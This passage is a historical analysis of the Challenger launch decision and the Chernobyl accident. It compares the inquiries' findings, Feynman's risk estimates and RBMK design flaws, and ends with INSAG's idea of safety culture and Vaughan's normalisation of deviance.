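Some newspapers suggested that someone outside NASA pressed for the launch, perhaps so the crew could speak to President Reagan during his State of the Union address. Everyone involved in the decision denied this under oath. The denials alone are weak evidence, but the flight plan supports them. It included three live broadcasts, none connected with the speech, and NASA did not schedule such links in the first 48 hours of a mission.

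The House committee had "no doubt" that pressure to fly had created the atmosphere in which the accident happened. There is good evidence that this pressure strained staff, training and supplies. The evidence that it led to the decision about the O-rings is weaker, and consists mostly of what people at Thiokol sensed on the telephone and Mulloy's remark about waiting until April.

### What the commission told NASA to change

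The commission made nine recommendations. Some dealt with hardware, beginning with a new joint. Its main demands on the organisation were that NASA should:

- create a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator;
- give the programme manager real authority over the work of the separate centres, and bring astronauts into management;
- review every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, with outside experts auditing the review;
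- end the isolation of Marshall's management, by changing personnel if necessary;
- write a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, and record the main meetings before a launch;
- set a flight rate that its resources could support.

The House committee endorsed most of this but distrusted NASA's response on the flight rate. In March 1986 Richard Truly, the new head of space flight, had written that the agency would work out how much its staff could do and set the rate accordingly. By July, NASA was writing about the "maximum achievable safe flight rate", which the committee feared would again leave no margin for the unexpected. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* projected a ceiling of 14 flights a year. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that NASA had lowered the ceiling to ten and flown eight times in fiscal year 1991. NASA did therefore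 abandon the old targets, although the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 raised doubts about how well its other reforms had lasted.

### Feynman on risk and past success

In a separate appendix to the commission's report, Richard Feynman examined how NASA judged risk. He found that people in the programme put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

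Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure and NASA's management 1 in 100,000, but engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000. For solid rockets, a range safety officer, whose job was to protect the public from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They said that with a crew aboard the probability of success was necessarily close to 1, which amounts to assuming that a shuttle is safe because it needs to be.

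Feynman suggested two reasons for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure and communicated too little with their own engineers. A third possibility is that few of them had ever tried to calculate the risk. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the House committee that the agency had estimated the probability of losing a shuttle only when the Department of Energy asked it to, for flights carrying radioactive material. Otherwise NASA listed how each part could fail and what would result, but did not estimate how likely each failure was. It therefore had 748 parts in the most critical category and no way to rank them.

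Managers relied on experience instead of such estimates. Mulloy told the House committee that he had considered erosion an acceptable risk because NASA had seen it on the second flight and the latest case was not as bad. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* proved little about the shuttle's safety. If every flight has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. This is 79 per cent if *p* is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and 38 per cent if *p* is 1 in 25, the historical rate for rockets, so NASA could easily have had the same run at either rate.

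Setting (1 − *p*)^24, the probability of 24 straight successes, equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.117. At 95 per cent confidence, the successes alone therefore exclude only failure rates above about 12 per cent, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100 in this way would take about 300 straight successes, or more than 12 years of flying at 24 flights a year. The record also could not settle the argument between engineers and managers, whose estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. The 24 successes were almost certain at the managers' estimated failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 79 per cent likely at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate.

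The calculation is simplified, because the risk varied between flights and probably rose in cold weather. It also counts a flight as a success even if the seals came back burned. Feynman also argued that a dangerous machine usually has near misses before a disaster, and that these near misses, including the O-ring erosion, are evidence of the danger. Managers had instead claimed a "safety factor of three" because the ring had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry undamaged, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

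He did not find this attitude everywhere at NASA. He praised the group responsible for the shuttle's flight software, where a separate team tried to break each program before it flew.

### The House committee's disagreement

The House committee published its own report in October 1986. It accepted most of the commission's findings, including the criticism of Marshall for keeping Thiokol's concerns from Aldrich and Moore. But it identified the underlying problem as "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors, rather than poor communication. In its view, they had enough information about the joints, but did not grasp how serious it was and chose to keep flying while they worked through a 27-month programme of repairs.

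Its best evidence was the August 1985 briefing. Thiokol's charts listed the field joint as the highest concern, and everyone present had a technical background. Yet Weeks, Moore's deputy, who chaired the meeting, told Moore afterwards that it was safe to continue flying. The Rogers Commission had concluded that this briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, which is hard to reconcile with its emphasis on uninformed decision-makers.

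The House committee was also less impressed by Thiokol's warning the night before the launch. NASA had tried several times to launch the previous shuttle at temperatures below 53°F, at least once in the low 40s, and McDonald could not recall anyone at Thiokol raising the cold as a concern. These seem to have been air temperatures, so the joints may have been warmer. Boisjoly explained that nobody had expected such severe cold to occur before the joint was fixed. The committee concluded that Thiokol's advice had been inconsistent and that its arguments may have seemed weaker at the time than they do in hindsight.

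The committee found no evidence that Aldrich or Moore would have stopped the launch if they had heard about the teleconference. It noted that when Rockwell would not give unqualified approval because of the ice, Aldrich went ahead on the advice of NASA's own engineering managers. With the O-rings, he would also have had Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch.

### Who knew what

The testimony makes it possible to check both accounts against what each official knew before the launch.

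| Official | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy, booster manager at Marshall | The history of erosion, the launch constraint, Thiokol's case about the cold | How many Thiokol engineers still objected |
| Lucas, director of Marshall | That some at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F | That its engineers still objected |
| Aldrich, programme manager in Houston | That erosion had occurred, from brief notes in reviews | The August briefing, the constraint, Thiokol's objections |
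| Weeks, deputy head of space flight | The history of erosion, the lack of a reliable backup | The measurements of O-rings in the cold |
| Moore, head of space flight | The damage from April 1985, Weeks's advice to continue | The constraint, Thiokol's objections |

The House committee has the better case on erosion, because some knowledge of it had reached every level and the people who knew most were among the most confident. The commission has the better case on the effect of cold. Weeks said he first saw the measurements of cold rubber after the accident. McDonald thought the word "resiliency" at the top of a chart had conveyed the point in August, but he conceded that it might have been lost.

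Each failure also made the other worse. Marshall reported little about erosion because its engineers had judged it acceptable, and headquarters then made its own judgement from an incomplete report. In July 1985, for example, Moore learned that Marshall would deal with the damage from April by testing the joints at a higher pressure. According to the Rogers Commission, apparently nobody told him that crews had already used that pressure on four nozzle joints and that all four had eroded.

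The inquiries disagreed less about the final night than it seems. The commission claimed that officials who knew *all* the facts would probably have waited, whereas the House committee doubted that news of the teleconference alone would have been enough to delay the launch. Timing probably mattered more than either inquiry acknowledged. If Aldrich had been told after 11 p.m., he would have heard about a concern that Thiokol had raised and then withdrawn. If Reinartz had called him in the early evening, as Lovingood urged, Aldrich might have joined the main call and heard Thiokol recommend against launching. Like Hardy, he might have refused to overrule that recommendation. That could have saved *Challenger* on 28 January, but the next flight would still have used the same joint.

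## Chernobyl and its two official explanations, 1975 to 1992

Unlike the NASA staff who knew most about the O-rings, who took part in the decision to fly, the people who knew most about the Chernobyl reactor's faults worked in institutes in Moscow, and nobody had explained those faults to the operators. The first official account, in 1986, blamed the operators for breaking rules. The second, in 1992, found that one of the most important of those rules had never existed, and gave far more weight to the reactor's design.

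### Why an RBMK could run away at low power

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and power stays constant when each generation of neutrons causes as many splits as the one before. Reactivity measures the departure from this balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them better at splitting uranium. Water flowed past the fuel in about 1,660 separate channels and carried the heat away. Operators adjusted reactivity with 211 rods that absorbed neutrons.

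Water absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. When more of the water in an RBMK boiled, more neutrons survived to split uranium, and the graphite still slowed them. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and the resulting change in reactivity the "void coefficient". This coefficient is negative in most other reactors, where the water slows the neutrons and boiling dampens the reaction. In an RBMK with well-used fuel it was positive, so a rise in power made more steam, which could raise the power further.

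The danger depends on a small share of neutrons, roughly one in 200, that emerge seconds after an atom splits instead of at once. Engineers write this share as β (beta). While reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for control rods to manage. Above β it can grow without them, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. According to the IAEA, replacing all the water in a normally running RBMK with steam would have added 4 to 5 β of reactivity.

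A new RBMK did not have this problem, because crews loaded it with about 240 extra absorbers. They removed these as the fuel wore out, which got more energy from each load of fuel but raised the void coefficient. At Leningrad's first reactor, the measured effect went from −0.22 β with 211 extra absorbers to +5.1 β with 32. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl had one extra absorber left in April 1986. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by 2 β and then fall below zero as the core filled with steam, so a reactor that lost its water would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave a rise of 5 β.

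At high power, the heating of the fuel helped to limit the reaction. At low power the core contained little steam, so a small rise in power changed the steam content much more, and the void effect could outweigh all other effects. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the fatal test, wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that the RBMK was most dangerous below about 40 per cent of full power. Before the accident nobody had calculated or measured these effects below 50 per cent, and the rules set no minimum power. Operators also had less information at low power, because they lost the automatic control that used detectors inside the core and had to rely on detectors around its side. These were all at mid-height, so they could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom.

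The position of the control rods also mattered. Xenon-135, a by-product of fission that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up for several hours after a reduction in power. Operators compensated by withdrawing rods. The absorption still provided by rods in the core was called the operating reactivity margin and expressed as an equivalent number of rods. The instructions called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods in normal running and required an immediate shutdown at 15. The control desk had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 metres away calculated it every 10 to 15 minutes. Operators thought the margin helped them spread power evenly across a core almost 12 metres wide. They did not know that a low margin raised the void coefficient or that it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

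The danger came from the shape of the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When the absorber was withdrawn, the graphite kept water out of the space it had left, so the rod had more effect when it was reinserted. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber could have any effect there. If nearly all the rods were fully withdrawn, an emergency shutdown, or "scram", caused this effect in all of them at once, which engineers call a positive scram.

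Investigators later calculated how an emergency shutdown would have worked at different margins. At 30 rods it reduced reactivity strongly, at 15 it removed less than 1 β in the first six seconds, and at seven it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The rods needed 18 seconds to travel the full height of the core, too slow to stop a surge that had already begun. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst fuel channels. If more burst, the pressure could lift the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and tear the remaining channels apart.

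Soviet safety rules in force since the mid-1970s called for designers either to avoid a reactor in which a rise in power could cause a further rise in this way or to prove that it was safe. The RBMK's designers did neither. The rules also required designers to list every departure from them and get the regulator's permission. The RBMK's designers listed none, so the paperwork gave no sign that the reactor needed a waiver like the one NASA's managers had signed for the booster joint.

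### Warnings that did not reach the operators, 1975 to 1984

The planners of the Chernobyl plant compared three types of reactor in 1967 and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries first chose a gas-cooled design, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer of Chernobyl who later led the Soviet regulator's inquiry, told Nuclear Engineering International that economics always took priority over safety. He said the government wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas, and that Soviet industry could not mass-produce the steel vessels needed for the main alternative to the RBMK.

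The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when an accident at Leningrad's first reactor released radioactive material. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. The experts who reviewed RBMK safety afterwards were more worried about the design. According to Dyatlov, a commission recommended in 1976 that the designers lower the void coefficient, change the control rods and install a faster shutdown system. He also wrote that the ministry's scientific council set a limit of 0.5 per cent, or roughly 1 β, on the void effect. Dyatlov had reasons to stress what the designers had been told, but Steinberg's inquiry also found that scientists had asked in 1976 for a faster shutdown system.

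The designers raised the proportion of fissile uranium in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 per cent and added automatic controls for separate regions of the core. But as the new fuel was used up, the void effect climbed back towards 5 β. In 1977 the chief designer proposed a partial remedy for the rods: an emergency signal would also drive short absorbers into the bottom of the core. Most plants, including reactor 4, never received it.

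In 1980, six years before the accident, the design institute listed conditions that made an RBMK less safe. They included worn fuel, a low reactivity margin, a high flow of water and uneven distribution of power at low output. All of these were present on the night of the accident. They are easy to pick out with hindsight, and the institute did not predict that they would occur together, but the list's implications for safety could have gone into the operating instructions.

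The IAEA also considered a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl's reactor 1 a sign of major weaknesses in RBMKs. It found that this accident and the one at Leningrad had led to very limited changes at most. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

In November and December 1983, physicists discovered the positive scram by experiment while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's reactor 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power could add reactivity. It thought closer study would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". Its scientists proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely.

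In February 1984, the chief designer wrote to all the RBMK plants that he intended to impose such a limit. Operators would be able to withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and would have to leave the others at least half a metre inside the core. He never imposed the limit, and it might not have been enough, because Steinberg's commission found that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. According to Dyatlov, the designers had drawn up a better rod by December 1984, but reactor 4 still had the old ones when it exploded 16 months later.

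The plants heard about a proposed limit on the rods, but nobody explained to the operators that the emergency button could increase the power. The effect of cold was similarly left out of Thiokol's briefing on its way up to NASA headquarters. The organisation of the Soviet nuclear industry made such omissions more likely. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also worked on nuclear weapons, was responsible for the design, while the Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the designers' ministry. Vaughan would call some of the silence structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps people from seeing a danger without anyone hiding it, but the false explanation of the Leningrad accident looks more like concealment.

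The designers' main excuse was that the conditions for a positive scram would never arise, a view the IAEA found to be widespread. Like the belief that the O-rings had a wide margin, it was a judgement about probability that nobody had properly tested. The operators had also seen evidence against this view. Dyatlov recalled that alarms for excessive power had sometimes sounded just after an emergency shutdown. The staff could not explain the alarms and took them for false signals, but he later concluded that the power surges had been real.

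### The turbine test of 25 and 26 April 1986

The test was a safety measure. If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the pumps would need power until the emergency diesel generators could take over. The designers proposed to get it from a turbine still spinning after its steam had been cut off. Reactor 4 had entered service in December 1983 without a test of this arrangement. Engineers had tried it at reactor 3 in 1982, but the turbine did not supply suitable current for long enough. Further trials followed in 1984 and 1985. Soviet rules did not require the plant to get approval for the test from the designers or the regulator.

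| Time | Event | Heat output (megawatts) | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators start to reduce power | not given | 31 |
| 07:10 | Reactor running at about half power | 1,500 | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Crew disconnect the emergency cooling; grid controller asks them to wait | about half power | not given |
| 15:20 | Reactor still supplying the grid | about half power | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction | about half power | 26 |
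| 26 April, 00:28 | Power collapses during a change of control system | 500, falling to 30 | not given |
| 01:03 | Operators stabilise the reactor | 200 | not given |
| 01:22:30 | Last full record before the test | 200 | 8 |
| 01:23:04 | Steam to the turbine is shut off | 200 | not given |
| 01:23:40 | Operator presses the emergency button | 200 | not given |
| 01:23:43 | First alarms for excessive power | above 530 | not given |

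The reactor's full output was 3,200 megawatts of heat. On the morning of 25 April the margin fell below 15 rods, and the crew should have shut the reactor down, but they kept it running for more than six hours. According to the operating log, the computer was leaving 12 automatic control rods out of its calculation, so the true margin may have been higher. But the instructions did not cover a faulty calculation, and Steinberg's commission assumed that the staff had broken the limit deliberately. The margin later recovered as the xenon decayed, so this breach did not cause the accident.

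In the afternoon, the controller of the Kiev grid asked the plant to postpone the test. The crew left the emergency cooling system disconnected for the next 11 hours, longer than planned. Late in the evening, they resumed lowering the power, aiming for about 700 megawatts. At 00:28, while an engineer was transferring the reactor from one automatic control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts. The cause is still uncertain. More xenon built up, and the operators had to withdraw more control rods to bring the power back to 200 megawatts.

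Dyatlov decided to hold the test there. By 01:07 the crew had all eight main pumps running instead of the usual six. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, and there was very little steam. The upper and lower parts of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors, with the heaviest concentration of xenon between them. Engineers at another plant used a magnetic tape to calculate that the margin had been eight rods, but they did so only after the accident.

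For 36 seconds the test went as planned. As the turbine slowed, four of the pumps slowed with it and the total flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent. The lower flow made a little more steam, but the automatic controls compensated and the power did not rise. The operator then pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button.

The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second. In the three seconds before the first alarms they would have travelled about 1.2 metres, almost exactly the length of the water column beneath the graphite. This is the distance expected if displacing that water set off the surge. The bottom of the core overheated, fuel broke up and channels burst, and the water in them turned to steam, which added more reactivity. Nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, an alarm indicated that channels had ruptured. The rods jammed about halfway down, and at 01:24 the operator logged severe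 shocks.

Nobody can reconstruct those seconds exactly. In one calculation, changing the initial distribution of power by 20 per cent changed the calculated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 times the starting level to 64 times. The order of events is clearer than the size of the surge. Steinberg's commission found nothing in the records that required the crew to intervene before they pressed the button. It also thought that, from about 00:30, the emergency system might have been unable to shut the reactor down without damaging the core. If so, cancelling the test and shutting down at once could also have destroyed the reactor, even though it would have looked like the cautious choice.

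### The 1986 explanation and the 1992 revision

Less than two weeks after the accident, the Soviet Union told the IAEA it was willing to share information, and the agency's board called a meeting of experts for August. The Soviet delegation, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, brought *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), which the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy had prepared using the findings of a government commission. The delegation attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules" by the staff.

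INSAG's first report, INSAG-1, largely followed that account, but it also recommended that designers make nuclear plants as invulnerable as possible to operators' mistakes. The panel expected some details to prove wrong. In INSAG-7, the 1992 revision, it reexamined the charges against the operators.

| Charge or criticism in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed |
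| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that "would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled protection against low water in the steam drums | A second level of protection remained in force |
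| They ran all eight pumps at full flow | No document forbade using all eight, but some pumps exceeded their flow limits |
| They let the power collapse through a mistake | The cause was unknown, and the control system may not have worked properly |
| They kept too few rods in the core | They did, but they probably did not know the margin or its full importance |

The most important correction concerned the positive scram, which the Soviet delegation had not told INSAG about in 1986. INSAG wrote in 1992 that if it had known about the rods, its first report would certainly have been different. It added that the fault was unacceptable whether or not it had caused the accident.

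Soviet specialists had reached a similar view within weeks. On 1 May 1986, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director that the design of the core had caused the accident, not the staff. By the end of May, a group of experts at the Ministry of Power had also blamed the rods and the void coefficient. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion and a failure of the pumps. The data contradicted all of them except the effect of the rods. Nevertheless, at two meetings in June, a scientific council reduced the causes to errors by the staff.

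Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that he still did not understand why the people who knew first had presented the other version in Vienna. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, had been told that the designers had made serious errors. He guessed that the design ministry had then persuaded the government to hide them to protect the industry's reputation, but he had no direct evidence of how the decision was made.

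### What changed the verdict

Analysts abroad began to doubt the first explanation when they tried to reproduce the accident from the Soviet figures. Some found that steam alone did not produce such a violent surge, so they looked for another source of reactivity and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987.

Engineers inside the Soviet Union had another clue that the operators were not solely to blame. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities had announced changes to the remaining RBMKs. They put 30 extra absorbers into each core, and later 80, doubled the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30, and stopped operators from withdrawing rods completely. Few of these changes would have been necessary if the operators had been the whole problem.

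In February 1990 the Soviet nuclear regulator set up a commission under Steinberg to reinvestigate the accident. By his account, the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him the recorded data. He found the material in the files of the criminal case against Chernobyl's staff, which were contaminated with radioactive dust and stored in a separate room at the Supreme Court. His commission compared the design with the regulations clause by clause. It also used a study by the pumps' designers, which ruled out one of the main rival explanations by showing that the pumps worked steadily until the surge began.

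The commission confirmed that the operators had committed four breaches of the instructions, but found that only one, the low margin, had helped to cause the accident. Psychologists who had studied the plant's staff considered them neither better nor worse than those at other Soviet plants, which undermined the idea that an unusually reckless crew explained the accident.

Steinberg had worked at Chernobyl and restarted its surviving reactors, so he was not neutral. But the strongest support for his findings came from a group with the opposite interest, which included the heads of the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute. Its separate 1991 report listed three drawbacks of the RBMK: too little automatic protection against unauthorised operation, a variable void coefficient, and a slow shutdown system that could add reactivity when the margin was too low. The IAEA printed both Soviet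 reports with INSAG-7. The two groups still disagreed about emphasis, and in 1990 the design institute had argued that the rods alone could not have caused the destruction. Steinberg's commission replied that, after four years, nobody had produced evidence of an additional cause.

INSAG-7 still held that the operators had made serious errors of judgement, though it accepted that their instructions were poor and contradictory and that the control room made unsafe conditions hard to detect. In particular, when they could not get back to 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. INSAG called the failure to correct the rods "reprehensible" but used "most reprehensibly" for the changes to the test. The failure to correct the rods seems to deserve the harsher wording, because the designers had known about the problem for more than two years, while the operators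 had about an hour and no reason to suspect the emergency button.

### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov was in the control room during the accident and received a large dose of radiation. A Soviet court later convicted him of criminal mismanagement, and he remained in prison until October 1990. He had a strong personal interest in the verdict, but he was also one of the few surviving witnesses.

Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov rejected INSAG's description of the scram as a contributory factor. He argued that this implied a surge had already begun when the operator pressed the button, and that no inquiry had found one. He said the operator had pressed it calmly, because the test was over. Steinberg later said the same, although in 1991 his commission had been unable to establish why the button was pressed. The instruments recorded no emergency signal before then, which fits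 Dyatlov's version better than a desperate attempt to stop a runaway reactor, though they cannot show what the operator was thinking.

Dyatlov also disputed the meaning of the 700-megawatt figure. He said he had written it into the test plan because the crew expected to check steam valves that needed a lot of power. After the power collapsed, he said, he settled for 200 megawatts because it was enough for the turbine test and the regulations allowed it. INSAG maintained that the crew had been unable to reach 700. Either way, nobody analysed the new conditions before the test went ahead. It is less clear whether the original plan would have been safe. Steinberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, while Dyatlov insisted that the reactor could explode at that power too.

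Dyatlov conceded that the staff had let the margin fall to eight rods but argued that this hardly mattered. By his calculation, being seven rods short of the permitted minimum raised the void effect by 0.14 per cent, when it was already 2.5 to 3 per cent, so the breach added only about a twentieth to the danger from steam. But his calculation leaves out the effect of the rods during a shutdown. The investigators' figures suggest that the emergency rods would have reduced reactivity slightly with a margin of 15 but increased it with a margin of seven. The breach therefore mattered more than Dyatlov allowed, even though the staff had no way of knowing why.

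He complained more broadly that the operators could not have detected the danger. No alarm warned of a low margin, and he asked whether they were supposed to notice it "by smell, or touch". Steinberg's commission gave him some support with an example in which nobody breaks a rule. A reactor is at full power with a margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cuts it back to 200 or 300 megawatts, as the instructions allowed. Within about an hour, xenon could reduce the margin to less than 15. The operators would then have to shut the reactor down, which could cause the same accident.

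Dyatlov thought INSAG had stood by its first verdict because it was embarrassed to abandon it. He may have been partly right, but the panel's criticism of the test does not depend on the discredited charges. A crew that cannot create the planned conditions for a test has a good reason to stop, even if it knows of no specific danger. Many accounts still divide responsibility between the designers and the plant. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes the accident to a flawed design and inadequately trained personnel in *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, updated in April 2026. That is fair only if "inadequately trained" includes what the designers had failed to tell the staff.

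### Safety culture

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report, but for several years nobody defined it precisely. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (1991), published by the IAEA and also known as INSAG-4, defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

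The definition covers both attitudes and organisation, and INSAG set out what it expected of each group:

- **Governments and regulators.** Governments should give regulators enough money, staff and legal power, and protect them from interference. Regulators should deal openly with the plants but keep their distance, and should write clear requirements without prescribing every detail.
- **Managers.** They should define who is responsible for what, and arrange independent scrutiny of unusual tests. They should not reward output alone, and should not punish mistakes in a way that encourages people to hide them.
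- **Staff.** They should understand their task, ask what could go wrong, follow procedures, report problems and stop to think when something unexpected happens.
- **Designers and researchers.** Designers should seek outside expertise where they lack it. Researchers should make sure that relevant findings reach the people accountable for safety in good time.

Several of these demands directly address what had gone wrong. Independent scrutiny of the turbine test might have led someone to ask what would happen at low power. A duty to pass on research findings would have covered the 1983 rod tests. INSAG-7 therefore found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, not just at Chernobyl.

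The term "safety culture" is nevertheless vague. INSAG admitted in 1991 that there was no consensus on its meaning, and expected most organisations to respond that they already did everything it described. The term can also lead to circular reasoning, in which investigators infer a poor safety culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident. INSAG-4 does not entirely avoid this, since it treats a plant's long-term safety record as evidence of its culture.

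A related criticism is that the idea of safety culture shifts blame from equipment and decisions to people's attitudes. INSAG-4 gives some grounds for this, since its introduction traces almost every problem at a nuclear plant to human error of some kind, and it calls the section on individuals especially important. INSAG-7 is a clearer example. The panel withdrew its claim that the rules forbade disconnecting the emergency cooling and accepted that doing so had not affected the accident. It then cited the long disconnection as evidence of a poor safety culture, replacing the specific charge with a criticism of the operators' attitude.

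INSAG answered the charge of vagueness by looking for visible signs. An outsider cannot measure a questioning attitude, but can check whether a safety unit reports to senior management, how long safety equipment stays out of service and whether managers act on review findings. INSAG-4 includes a long set of questions for this purpose, meant to prompt self-examination, not to serve as a pass-or-fail checklist. An organisation could still give good answers without behaving well, and INSAG acknowledged that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

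Steinberg's commission gave the best reply on the question of blame. It concluded that the operators' ignorance of the reactor's dangers revealed a lack of safety culture mainly among the designers and the organisation that ran the plants. It also found that the ministries and institutes that made the main decisions did not bear full responsibility for the results, and that successive reorganisations had abolished some of the bodies involved. This left the Soviet Union with what the commission called "dangerous facilities for which no one is responsible", a problem that no change of attitude in the control room could have solved.

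## Normalisation of deviance: Vaughan's account, its critics and the Columbia accident, 1996 to 2003

Ten years after the *Challenger* accident, Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan (2004) recalled in *Theorizing disaster* that she had set out to study the accident as an example of organisational misconduct, to compare with corporate crime and police misconduct. Her definition of misconduct required people to have broken rules, but 13 months into the project she found that NASA's rules had allowed the three most controversial violations that the Rogers Commission had alleged.

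Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of the interviewees had never testified to the commission.

When commissioners heard that Mulloy had "waived" a launch constraint, they assumed that he had ignored it. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording an extra review and allowing an exception, so it was evidence that people had followed procedure. Feynman had been astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. "The Acceptable Risk Process", a NASA document from 1981, explained that engineers could not remove every danger from an experimental vehicle, so before each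 launch they had to decide whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

These corrections weaken the charge of misconduct, but they do not show that the reviews were sound. Mulloy justified his waivers by citing a stronger leak check, which crews had already used on nozzle joints that eroded anyway. Vaughan is also less convincing about the engineers' memos. She treats Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" as the formal name of a category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. But he also called the outcome a "jump ball" and asked for a dedicated team, which goes well beyond restating a classification. She is right that he did not ask NASA to stop flying until the night before the launch.

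### The five-step cycle

Vaughan found that decisions about the O-rings followed the same sequence again and again:

1. Engineers found a signal of potential danger, such as a burned ring in a recovered booster.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence, usually with new tests or calculations.
4. Engineers and managers officially accepted the risk.
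5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

If the shuttle returned safely, the decision in step 4 became a precedent. Engineers then compared new damage with what they had last accepted instead of with the original design. The first standard was no damage. After the erosion of 1981, the standard became the worst damage yet seen, and in 1984 it became a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch. By the end of 1985, the booster project no longer counted erosion as an anomaly. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

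Suppose a team follows such a rule and accepts any damage up to 20 per cent worse than the worst it has accepted before. After five rounds it could be accepting 1.2^5, or about two and a half times, the original damage, although no single step looked reckless. If the team had compared all new damage with the first case, it would have objected in the second round, when the damage reached 1.44 times the original. The real steps at NASA were larger, and engineers documented them. The normalisation of deviance can therefore happen even when people make each decision openly and carefully, if they rarely compare the latest damage with the original.

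Good engineering can follow the same five steps. A design standard is partly a prediction, and experience sometimes shows that it was too strict. Revising it is reasonable if engineers have worked out why the hardware behaved unexpectedly, but not if their only evidence is that nothing terrible happened. NASA's engineers could not easily tell the difference. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, they had no O-ring readings during a flight and had to wait for the boosters to come back. A safe return could look like proof that the latest repair had worked.

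### The culture of production and structural secrecy

The cycle describes how the standard changed. To explain why engineers kept accepting more damage, Vaughan introduced the "culture of production", meaning the shared assumptions of people who work to budgets and deadlines within a hierarchy, including that compromises between cost, schedule and safety are an ordinary part of the job. It overlaps with production pressure, but people can notice and resist pressure, whereas the culture affects what they consider reasonable. Vaughan traced it partly to engineers' professional training and partly to the White House and Congress, which had cut the shuttle's budget and made efficiency the measure of its success.

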